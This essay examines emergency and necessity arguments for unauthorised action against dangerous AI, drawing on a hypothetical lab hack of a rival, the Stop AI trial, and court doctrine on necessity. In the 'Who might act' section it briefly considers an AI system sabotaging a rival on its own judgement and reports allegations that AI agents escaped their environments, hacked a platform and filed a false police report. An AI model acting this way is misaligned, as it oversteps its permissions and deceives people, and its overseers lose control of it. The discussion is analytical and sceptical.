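# Emergency and necessity arguments for unauthorised action on AI

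## The argument and the terms it uses

An emergency or necessity argument is an argument that someone may break a rule, or act without the permission they would normally need, because nothing else will prevent a much greater harm. Criminal defendants make such arguments when they plead necessity, and governments make them when they declare emergencies. More recently, people have begun to make them about artificial intelligence. Some researchers and company heads believe that AI systems far more capable than humans could kill everyone. If they are right, one question is whether a person able to prevent this must first get authorisation. Authorisation here means advance permission from a body entitled to give it, such as a legislature, a court or the people affected.

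Suppose the head of an AI laboratory comes to believe, on good but incomplete evidence, that a competitor's newest system will escape its owner's control in about three weeks, and that nobody will then be able to switch it off. The competitor's datacentre is in another country, where the home regulator has no power. A court would need months, and the two governments barely communicate. The laboratory has a model that could break into the competitor's network and wipe the dangerous system. No law permits the break-in, and nobody has asked the people in either country whose lives are at stake. May the laboratory head order it? A defence official who could destroy the datacentre with a missile would face much the same question.

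The case for answering yes is the emergency argument. It has five premises:

1. Stakes. The threat is human extinction.
2. Urgency. The threat will arrive before anyone can obtain authorisation.
3. Last resort. No authorised act would avert it.
4. Effectiveness. The unauthorised act probably would avert it, without doing comparable harm.
5. Override. When premises 1 to 4 hold, the need for authorisation gives way.

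Stakes, urgency, last resort and effectiveness are factual claims, mostly forecasts. Override is a claim about what people are permitted to do, and someone can accept the other four and still reject it.

### What each premise needs

The laboratory head would have only an estimate of the probability of extinction, and such estimates vary widely. A 2023 survey of AI experts, cited in *New Humanist* (2025), found a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), if anyone achieves it, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent within 30 years without strong regulation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put it well below 1 per cent. These estimates concern the technology in general, but the laboratory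 head needs one for a particular system in a particular month. The section on emergencies that are predicted rather than observed discusses how far a contested forecast can justify action.

That section and the one on necessity as a legal defence also test urgency. The three-week wait is probably a smaller difficulty than uncertainty about the danger. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel was prepared to accept that a danger can be imminent even if a bomb will not explode for a few days or weeks, provided that the danger is certain to materialise and there is no other way to prevent it. The laboratory head could therefore meet the court's standard for timing without showing that the danger is certain.

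The judgement would also be hard to confirm. *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, a paper in political theory, points out that nearly all earlier theories of crisis government assume a threat that is already present or about to strike. Those theories also rely on later approval from people who experienced the emergency or watched someone stop it. If the break-in works, nobody will see the catastrophe it averted, and the competitor can insist that none was coming.

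It is hard to establish that an unauthorised act is a last resort, because authorised routes often exist, even if they are slow or uncertain. In November 2026 four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks to have the court restrain the developers of the most advanced AI under existing consumer and business law. The suit may fail, and a Californian injunction would do little about a datacentre abroad, but a poor chance of success doesn't show that no authorised act would avert the harm. It also matters why no authorised body will act. If a legislature cannot meet in time, the question is still open, but if it heard the evidence and voted no, someone who acts anyway is overruling its decision. In that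 case, "no authorised act would avert it" comes close to meaning "the authorised people disagree with me". The section on emergency and national-security powers used on AI is also relevant here, since the more a government can already do lawfully, the less often anyone can claim to have run out of lawful options.

One objection to the claim of effectiveness comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) held that unlawful violence could not prevent this. If one executive were removed, the company would hire another, and if one company were ruined, its rivals would buy the chips. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, in his view, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.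 Only a ban that applies everywhere would help, and only states can enforce one. A commenter on the essay suggested that an attacker might hope to gain time by removing someone who drives the race. That hope is coherent, but a short delay helps only if somebody uses it, and Yudkowsky expects violence to lose the movement for a ban the public sympathy it needs. His objection is strong against attacks on single people or firms, but weaker against an act that would stop every developer at once, a possibility discussed in the section on the dispute over unauthorised acts. The other half of the premise, that the act does no comparable harm, depends partly on what emergency powers have done in practice.

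The moral and political disagreement is about override. One section covers whether extinction stakes can defeat limits that people otherwise treat as binding. Another covers whether law can govern a state of exception, in which rulers suspend ordinary law to meet a threat to the political order. The worry behind both is that the premise may be too convenient. *New Humanist* imagined AI experts in a future panic dismissing public input, judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries, on the ground that extinction cannot be undone.

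### Legality, legitimacy and moral permission

The laboratory head's break-in would be unlawful almost anywhere, but that does not settle whether it would be legitimate or morally permissible. An act is legal if the law in force allows it. Legitimacy, as used here, requires that whoever exercises power is properly authorised, follows a fair procedure and is accountable. An act is morally permissible if the actor does no wrong, all things considered, by doing it.

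NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 shows how an action's legality, legitimacy and morality can differ. The barrister Mark Littman QC, writing in *Kosovo: illegal, but moral?*, reported that a House of Commons committee had found the war illegal but "moral", although British ministers had insisted that it was lawful. Its legitimacy was mixed, because the governments that took part had agreed on it together and answered to their own voters, but the UN Security Council had not authorised it and the people being bombed had no say. An independent international commission nevertheless called the war "illegal but legitimate". The philosopher N. P. Adams, in *Institutional Legitimacy*, notes that people often use "legitimate" to mean "justified". In that sense the commission's phrase means nearly the same as the committee's, but in the narrower sense a war can be morally right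 and still lack legitimacy.

Philosophers dispute the narrower sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), some theorists judge legitimacy by the procedure through which power operates, while others look at least partly to the values it achieves. Philip Pettit is close to the procedural side, holding that a state that imposes its order in an inappropriate way is illegitimate even if the order is just. Joseph Raz's account gives more support to the laboratory head. For Raz, an authority is justified if people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Everyone has reason to avoid extinction, so perhaps someone who really can see it coming has a claim to be obeyed. But Raz's account concerns directives that people could follow, and someone who breaks in secretly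 gives nobody a directive. Also, if good results were enough for legitimacy, a successful act would be legitimate already, and the override premise would have nothing to override.

On Adams's theory, the target's legitimacy also matters, because only a legitimate institution has a right to function without coercive interference. A company whose product is about to kill everyone may have forfeited that right. This would weaken its complaint against the break-in, but it would leave open who gets to decide that the right has been forfeited. The laboratory head is a competitor and so has a stake in that decision.

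### Excuse, justification and standing authority

Someone who accepts all five premises still has to say whether they prove that the act is excused, that it is justified, or that the actor now has standing authority to continue. These conclusions differ a good deal in strength, and much of the confusion in debates about emergencies comes from arguing for a weak one and then relying on a stronger one.

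The distinction between justification and excuse owes much to the philosopher J. L. Austin. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1961), a justification denies that the act was wrong, while an excuse denies that the agent was responsible for it. Criminal lawyers use "excuse" a little more loosely, for wrongful acts that the law declines to punish. Canada's Supreme Court treated necessity as an excuse in this sense in *Perka v The Queen* (1984), where the defendant did wrong but realistically had no other reasonable choice. A textbook chapter, *Provocation, Self-Defence, Necessity, and Duress*, quotes the court's summary: "Praise is indeed not bestowed, but pardon is". *Necessity as a Justification*, a critique of the decision, warns that treating necessity only as an excuse would lead to arguments built on fiction and casuistry.

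The emergency argument is meant to justify the act, not merely excuse it. If the emergency removes the need for authorisation, the laboratory head did nothing wrong by acting without it, and anyone else in the same position may do the same. An excuse would establish much less, and it may not be available, because the Canadian court based it on "normal human instincts" that overwhelm a person under pressure. That reasoning fits someone who breaks into a cabin in a blizzard, but not a company that spends three weeks planning an intrusion with its engineers and lawyers, and it is hard to see how it could fit an AI system.

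Standing authority is the strongest of the three conclusions, and the Israeli case shows why it does not follow from the others. The General Security Service interrogated terrorism suspects under internal directives that allowed investigators to shake them violently and tie them in a painful position for long periods. Several suspects and two human rights groups challenged these methods. The state argued that if a suspect knows where a ticking bomb is, an investigator who uses force to find it has a defence of necessity. It also argued that, since such an act would not be a crime, superiors could tell investigators in advance when to use force.

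The court was willing to assume that an individual investigator could plead necessity at a later trial, but it held that the defence could not provide authority for general directives. The court's president, Aharon Barak, described necessity as a defence for an individual's improvised reaction to an unpredictable event. Directives set general rules for situations that officials expect to recur, and authority for such rules has to come from legislation. Removing criminal liability from an act therefore does not authorise it. Barak added that an investigator who lacked authority might still escape punishment. Israeli law has a separate defence called "justification", which covers acts that the law required or authorised. The laboratory head could not be justified in that sense, so it is worth checking what people mean by the word before agreeing with them.

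The ruling concerns interrogation in one country, but its reasoning applies fairly easily to unauthorised action on AI. Suppose the break-in succeeds and the laboratory keeps its tool running inside other companies' networks, with a written policy on when to use it again. That policy needs its own authority, even if the original break-in was justified. Some constitutions transfer power when the proper body fails. *What are arguments from failure and when might we need them* gives the example of Article 356 of the Indian Constitution, which lets the President step in when constitutional government in a state breaks down. The article specifies in advance both the trigger and who takes over, whereas the emergency argument specifies neither and leaves power with whoever happened to be able to act. The section on time limits, legislative votes and later review discusses whether anything can stop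 a single emergency act from growing into this kind of authority.

### Who might act

States are the most powerful candidates. They can shut down a datacentre, seize a model or forbid its release, often under existing laws. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, and the company disabled them for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Worldwide*, 2026). This objection concerns the order's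 legitimacy and would apply even if the order was legal. The department later withdrew the controls (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

A company could act alone, as in the hypothetical. In a 2021 dialogue with fellow AI researcher Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that whoever first builds AI of roughly human generality would have to use it to stop later developers from destroying the world. Such a step is known as a pivotal act.

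Activists have fewer means. They might block the gates of a datacentre, or damage it, as the Plowshares movement damaged nuclear weapons in the 1980s. An argument that would justify blocking a gate and accepting arrest does not necessarily justify throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as an attacker did in 2026.

An AI system might also act on its own judgement, for instance by sabotaging a rival system that it considers dangerous. The nonprofits' complaint alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their environments within OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. It also alleges that an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These allegations make unauthorised action by an AI a practical concern, though nothing in them suggests that any system was reasoning from necessity.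 If an AI did reason that way, the judgement that an emergency exists would come from a system whose reliability is in doubt.

Any of these actors could use the argument to speed up AI as well as to stop it. *New Humanist* described AI leaders who seem to believe that their own superintelligence will save humanity and that their rivals' will destroy it. A laboratory head who thinks this way can use the same five premises to conclude that the emergency permits skipping a safety test or a licence to finish first.

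## Necessity as a legal defence for people, governments and states

Courts heard emergency arguments long before anyone made them about AI, and they developed three bodies of law in response. Individuals plead necessity as a defence to a criminal charge. Governments that have acted unconstitutionally rely on the doctrine of state necessity, under which a court may uphold the act because the state's survival or order required it. States that have broken an obligation to another state can plead necessity in international law. The conditions for these pleas resemble the premises of stakes, urgency, last resort and effectiveness, so the cases give some idea of how a judge would treat the emergency argument.

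### Individuals

*R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884) is the leading English case. After the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, four sailors spent nearly three weeks in an open boat with two tins of turnips and a turtle they had caught. Tom Dudley, the captain, then killed the seventeen-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens. The three survivors ate his body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later.

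The jury found that no ship was in sight, that the men would probably have died without the killing, and that Parker, the weakest, would probably have died before them. These findings strongly favoured the defendants, but the judges still held that the killing was murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" In the boat, the man who decided that the killing was necessary also stood to gain from it. The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

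This rule would catch an English official who ordered a missile strike on a datacentre knowing that there were technicians inside. It wouldn't help to point out that the technicians would die anyway if humanity did, since much the same was true of Parker. (Whether the official would be morally wrong is a matter for the section on extinction stakes.)

English law has softened slightly since then. In *Re A* (2000), the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker girl, because otherwise both would die within months. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, requiring that the act avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, that it go no further than reasonably necessary, and that the harm it did be proportionate. He did not require an emergency in the ordinary sense. But the hospital had time to ask a court for permission and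 did so, which people who make the emergency argument say they cannot do.

The most permissive version is in the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under section 3.02, "Choice of Evils", conduct is justifiable if the actor believes it is necessary to avoid a harm, and if that harm is greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent. The belief only has to be sincere, but the court decides which harm is greater. Section 3.02 does not mention imminence, and it can cover even a killing. The laboratory head who breaks into a competitor's network would have a fair case under it, because a three-week wait would not rule out the defence and extinction is worse than computer intrusion.

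The section gives no defence where the legislature has plainly chosen to exclude one. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of federal law in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), reasoning that a defendant cannot use necessity to reopen a choice between values that Congress has already made. This is a problem for anyone who acts after losing a vote in the legislature. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them keep building. A prosecutor could argue that the legislature had considered the danger and settled on disclosure. I expect a defendant would reply that a disclosure law does not cover a system that is about to escape.

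California itself never adopted section 3.02. Its necessity defence comes from court decisions, and under the state's standard jury instruction a defendant must prove six things, each to the standard of more likely than not:

1. The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
2. There was no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
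4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A judge need not instruct the jury on necessity unless substantial evidence supports the defence, so defendants often lose the argument before the jury hears it.

### The Stop AI blockade

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, it wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. The public broadcaster KQED reported that one of them, Guido Reichstadter, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. According to the San Francisco District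 Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

The defendants admitted all this, so any defence had to come from the six elements. The emergency is the hardest for them to show. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher and one of those arrested, told reporters that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. California's courts accept that a defendant may have had a little time to think, but in *People v. Heath* (1989) the Court of Appeal described the threatened harm as lying in the immediate future. Three years is a long time by that standard, and Kaufmyn was describing a risk, not a certainty. Reichstadter answered that the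 companies are pushing everyone towards a cliff and nobody knows how close the edge is. He may be right that the last chance to act will come well before the harm does (see the section on predicted emergencies), but this is much broader than the usual meaning of "emergency".

Whether the protesters had an adequate legal alternative depends on the purpose of the blockade. If they wanted people to hear their warning, they could have given it from the sidewalk. If they wanted to stop OpenAI's work, a protest on the sidewalk would not have done that, but the chain could not do it either, because it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. They also had slower legal options, such as lobbying. After the trial, Kaufmyn said that the group was turning its attention to City Hall, because the legislators there are "the ones that need to stop those companies". That plan is sensible, but it comes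 close to conceding that the protesters had an adequate legal alternative.

The blockade clearly passes the test of not creating a greater danger, because a locked door is trivial compared with the harm the protesters feared. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end, but her office mentioned no injury in its announcement.

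There is also little reason to doubt that they were sincere. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail. But the element requires a belief that this particular act was necessary to prevent the harm, and Reichstadter himself said the blockades had drawn attention around the world and led to a subpoena for Sam Altman. Attention may have been a necessary step towards a ban, but the blockade would then be one step among many, most of which depended on other people.

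The same gap makes it hard to show that a reasonable person would have shared the belief. A defendant can find eminent scientists to say that the danger is real, and Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity as high as 20 per cent. But such evidence doesn't show that breaking the law would reduce the danger. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), which involved protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over US policy in El Salvador, a federal appeals court held that necessity is never available for "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law that is not itself the object of their protest. One reason was that such an act is unlikely to end the harm unless someone else decides to act. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, and Stop AI blocked the company it objected to, but the court's reasoning still applies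 fairly well to closing an office.

The activists can easily show the last element, that they did not substantially contribute to the emergency. Kaufmyn taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, and that work contributed little, if anything, to a race to build superintelligence.

So the blockade probably meets three of the elements, but the other three are seriously in doubt. The size of the threatened harm helps little, because it matters mainly when a court compares the danger avoided with the danger created, and a defendant has to prove every element. Under the California defence, an enormous threatened harm does not make up for the defendant's failure to use a legal alternative, even if an expected-value calculation would favour trespassing for a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

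#### The trial

Stop AI had planned to plead necessity before this blockade. A Stop AI notice for a January 2025 trial over three earlier blockades said that Reichstadter and the group's co-founder Sam Kirchner would use the defence. But Kaufmyn's trial in 2026 was the first of any Stop AI member in San Francisco. When it opened, her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, intended to argue necessity but did not yet know whether the judge would allow it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Mishaan had also subpoenaed Altman, hoping he would give evidence about the danger, but a court quashed the subpoena in December 2025.

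It is unclear whether Judge Michael Begert let the jury consider necessity, and if so, on what instructions. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) said the jurors were not persuaded that the fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests they considered it. Neither the district attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's coverage of the sentence mentions an instruction. Kaufmyn had Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, as an expert witness. His evidence would have been relevant to necessity, but the defence might also have used it to explain her intentions. The federal judge in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI had been stricter, ruling in April 2026 that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe scenarios, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported.

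In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four misdemeanour counts, which Local News Matters listed as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse during a riot. Mishaan said that Begert then dismissed the business interference charge because of First Amendment issues, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and to fines and fees that she could work off through 128 hours of community service. It also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order, but Gazetteer SF reported no appeal against the convictions. Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for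 an anti-AI protest, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

Her co-defendants' cases had not reached a jury by then. Kirchner missed a hearing in November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day because of threats that the authorities believed came from him. Stop AI's members had still not seen him when Kaufmyn's trial began. Police arrested Reichstadter again in December 2025 for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI, but he was free to speak outside City Hall on the first morning of her trial.

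Before the trial, Stop AI said a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the extinction threat from AI for the first time. The verdict reveals very little about that threat. Jurors give no reasons, and a trial verdict sets no precedent. These jurors could have believed everything Russell told them and still convicted because of the sidewalk.

#### Whether a later defendant could do better

Climate activists have been trying the same defence for longer, with mixed results. In January 2016 a judge in Washington State unusually allowed it for five people who had blocked an oil train, but a week later appeared to have withdrawn it from the jury's consideration, as Common Dreams (2016) reported. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled more favourably for George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil. It held that a legal alternative has to be effective to count as reasonable,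 and that a history of failed attempts could be enough to send the question to a jury. If California took this view, an AI activist with a long record of ignored petitions could argue more strongly that they had no reasonable legal alternative, but would still have difficulty showing that there was an emergency.

California's Court of Appeal has allowed a narrower defence in a case about animal-rights activists. It rejected the defendant's plea of necessity but held that he could argue that he had mistakenly believed necessity was a defence, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense"*. Such a mistake can defeat a charge that requires a specific intent, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the charges against Kaufmyn. The belief must be in good faith, and the animal-rights defendant had obtained opinions from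 a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful. A company that consulted its lawyers before a break-in might try a similar argument. But the argument concerns only what the defendant believed, so it does not support the override premise.

### Governments

When a government breaks its own constitution, judges have to decide whether its laws and appointments are valid. The government itself seldom faces criminal charges while it holds power.

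The modern doctrine of state necessity comes mainly from Pakistan. In October 1954 the Governor-General, Ghulam Mohammad, dissolved the Constituent Assembly, which was both the legislature and the body drafting a constitution. The Assembly's president sued. In March 1955 the Federal Court under Chief Justice Muhammad Munir ruled against him because the Assembly's constitutional laws had always needed the Governor-General's assent. Many had never received it, so the ruling voided dozens of laws and left much of the government without a legal basis. The Governor-General tried to revive the laws by ordinance, but the court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he then asked for its advice.

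In its answer, known as the 1955 Reference, the court said the Governor-General could treat the laws as valid provisionally, until a new elected assembly decided whether to ratify them. Munir cited an old maxim that necessity makes lawful what would otherwise be unlawful. The court's remedy was modest for an emergency measure, because it kept existing laws in force only for a short time and left the final decision to the assembly. But the crisis existed only because the Governor-General had dissolved the previous Assembly and the court had then ruled as it did.

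Pakistan's generals made much larger claims. When the army took power in 1958, the Supreme Court upheld the new order on a different theory from necessity, that a successful revolution creates its own legality. It overruled that decision in *Asma Jilani* (1972), calling General Yahya Khan a usurper after he had fallen from power. In *Begum Nusrat Bhutto* (1977) the court went back to necessity and validated General Zia-ul-Haq's coup, relying on his assurance that he would hold elections. Zia had originally promised elections within 90 days, and he stayed in power until his death in 1988. In *Zafar Ali Shah* (2000) the court validated General Pervez Musharraf's coup, gave him three years to hold elections and allowed him to amend the constitution in the meantime. A few months earlier, Musharraf had required judges to swear a new oath, and those who refused had lost their posts.

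In 2009, after Musharraf had resigned, the Supreme Court declared the emergency he had imposed in 2007 unconstitutional. In 2010 parliament amended the constitution to bar any court from validating its overthrow or suspension. The court had upheld the coups of 1958, 1977 and 1999 while the generals who led them were in power, and condemned Yahya Khan and the 2007 emergency only after the men responsible had left power. This record makes it doubtful that the judges who validated the coups were in a position to test whether they had been necessary.

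Cyprus is a better example for the doctrine's defenders. Its 1960 constitution divided offices between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, including seats on the highest courts. Fighting broke out between the communities in December 1963, Turkish Cypriot members stopped taking part in the government, and the two highest courts could no longer sit. The remaining members of parliament passed a law merging them into one, which the constitution did not allow. In *Attorney-General v Ibrahim* (1964) the new court upheld the law that had created it. One of the judges, Josephides, set out four conditions:

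- an imperative and inevitable necessity, or exceptional circumstances;
- no other remedy;
- a measure proportionate to the necessity;
- a temporary measure, lasting only as long as the exceptional circumstances.

The court also kept the power to decide whether these conditions were met. The necessity was genuine, unlike Zia's, because without some court nobody in Cyprus could have had a criminal appeal heard. The last condition has worked badly. The communities never reunited under the 1960 constitution, and the 1964 law, with amendments, was still in force some sixty years later. The law has lasted no longer than the circumstances, as Josephides required, but few people would call it temporary.

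The necessity plea failed in Fiji. In May 2000 an armed group led by George Speight seized parliament and took the prime minister hostage. The head of the armed forces, Frank Bainimarama, took over the government, declared the 1997 constitution abrogated and later installed an interim civilian administration. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer who had lost his home in the violence, asked the courts to declare that the constitution was still in force. In *Republic v Prasad* (2001) the Court of Appeal agreed with him. It accepted that Bainimarama could take emergency measures to restore order and deal with the hostage crisis, but held that he had not needed to abrogate the constitution to do so and that it should have resumed once the crisis had passed. The court also considered whether the new regime had become the lawful government simply by establishing itself, and found that the regime had not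 shown that the people accepted it.

The interim government responded by holding an election, which its own leader won, so the court victory did not return the elected prime minister to office. *Prasad* still contains the most useful distinction in these cases. Necessity may support whatever is needed to end a crisis without supporting a new constitutional order. It could therefore support a government that shut down every large AI datacentre for a month to contain an escaped system, but not one that used the escape to suspend elections or to keep control of the industry afterwards.

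### States

Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility is the standard statement of necessity in international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the Articles in 2001. A state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if it had no other way to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". Its act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation itself rules out the plea, or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

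The commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. The danger was visible to everyone, and Britain had tried other remedies and did little harm to anyone else. A covert attack on a working datacentre in another country would have none of these features, except the first if the attacker could show the danger to others.

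The leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, fearing damage to wetlands and to the wells that supplied Budapest with drinking water. Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty, argued that Hungary had broken it. The court applied an earlier draft of Article 25, which it treated as customary law. It accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest, but rejected its plea of necessity.

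Much of the judgment depends on the meaning of "imminent". The court held that imminence means immediacy or proximity and goes far beyond possibility. But it added that a long-term peril might count as imminent once it is established that the peril, however far off, is no less "certain and inevitable". Presumably, this is because those who wait when a harm is uncertain may learn that they never needed to break the rule, whereas waiting when it is certain cannot show this and may use up the time in which anyone could prevent the harm. A distant date still matters, but mainly because it leaves more time to find a lawful remedy.

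Hungary could not show that degree of certainty, and it had other remedies, such as treating the river water for Budapest, even if that was expensive. The court also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity are met, which is similar to Lord Coleridge's objection to Dudley.

The ruling helps the emergency argument on timing but weakens it on probability. A state that could prove that a particular AI system would kill everyone in ten years might satisfy the court's test today. But a 5 or 10 per cent chance falls far short of certain and inevitable, however terrible the outcome. The commission's commentary is somewhat less strict, allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The section on predicted emergencies covers how far that allowance could extend.

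Article 25 is also unlikely to excuse a state's use of force. Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, one from which no state may depart, and the ban on aggression is such a norm. A government that bombed a foreign datacentre would normally have to rely on self-defence or on authorisation from the Security Council. Necessity could more plausibly excuse a cyber operation that falls short of force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that a state could plead necessity for such an operation.

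| | Person (California) | Government (*Ibrahim*) | State (Article 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Emergency threatening significant bodily harm or evil | Imperative and inevitable necessity, or exceptional circumstances | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest |
| Alternatives | No adequate legal alternative | No other remedy | The act is the only way |
| Limit on harm | No greater danger than the one avoided | Proportionate to the necessity | No serious impairment of others' essential interests |
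| Duration | No separate condition | Only while the circumstances last | The obligation resumes when the necessity ends |
| Own part in the danger | No substantial contribution | Not among the four conditions | No contribution |

### A danger of one's own making

Pakistan's history suggests why the gap in the last row of the *Ibrahim* column matters. Without a rule on contribution, a ruler can create a crisis and then claim the powers needed to deal with it. California and Article 25 both have such a rule. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the court held that even if Hungary had proved necessity, it could not have relied on that defence, because it had helped to cause the situation. Hungary had signed the treaty, asked in 1983 to slow the work down, asked in early 1989 to speed it up, and suspended it a few months later.

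A country racing to build advanced AI could easily have a similar record. Suppose that a government subsidises its AI companies, relaxes safety rules so that they can keep ahead of a rival, and rejects a treaty that would have slowed everyone. The rival cuts corners to catch up, and its newest system begins to escape control. The government breaks into the rival's network to destroy the system and pleads necessity. It could say that the necessity arose from one faulty system, which it did not build. The rival would answer that the system was faulty because of the race. I think the rival has the stronger argument, at least if it can show that it rushed because of what the other country was doing. The rejected treaty would also be evidence that breaking in was not the only way to avert the danger.

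According to the commission's commentary, a state's contribution to the emergency bars the plea only if it is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Two tribunals reached different conclusions on this point in arbitrations over Argentina's economic collapse in 2001. In both cases, American investors in gas companies sued under the same investment treaty over much the same emergency measures. The tribunal in *CMS v Argentina* (2005) found that the government's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, and rejected the plea. The tribunal in *LG&E v Argentina* (2006) held that the investors had not proved such a contribution, and excused Argentina from liability for a period of about 17 months. The tribunals disagreed even though economists had studied the causes of the crisis for years. Tribunals could disagree at least as easily about who caused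 an AI race, and the outcome would depend heavily on which side had to prove it.

Article 25 applies only to states, so a company would face domestic law. Under the California instruction, the laboratory head would have to prove that the company had not substantially contributed to the emergency. That would be difficult for a firm that had spent years competing with the target for customers, chips and researchers. It would be hardest for a company that skipped a safety test to beat a dangerous rival to superintelligence, because the emergency it cited would be a race it was taking part in.

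The obvious objection to this rule is that following it could be disastrous. If a laboratory helped to cause a danger that only it can now stop, it surely should not let everyone die to respect a rule about clean hands. In 1985 the criminal law scholar Paul Robinson proposed that a person who culpably creates an emergency should keep the defence for the act that averts it, but be liable for having caused it. The Model Penal Code avoids part of the problem, because an actor who was reckless or negligent in creating the situation loses the defence only for offences that require no more than recklessness or negligence. Breaking into a network is normally an intentional crime, so a careless laboratory that did so might keep the defence under the Code but lose it in California.

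Robinson's approach seems right to me for a single act that actually averts a catastrophe. It gives the laboratory a reason to act and still holds it responsible for the race. It would work less well if the company could expect to be so powerful or popular after saving the world that nobody would prosecute it for its earlier recklessness. The advantage of a strict rule is that companies and governments would know, while still deciding how fast to go, that they could not plead the emergency later.

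The strict rule also leaves the plea to those with little power to avert the danger. Kaufmyn had done nothing to create the danger, but could only lock a door on a Saturday in response. For the purposes of Article 25, a small country with no AI industry would have contributed much less to the danger than the United States or China, but it would probably have no means of disabling a datacentre in either. The leading laboratories and the governments behind them are the most likely to have such means, but a court would first examine their own part in the race.

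## Whether law can govern the exception

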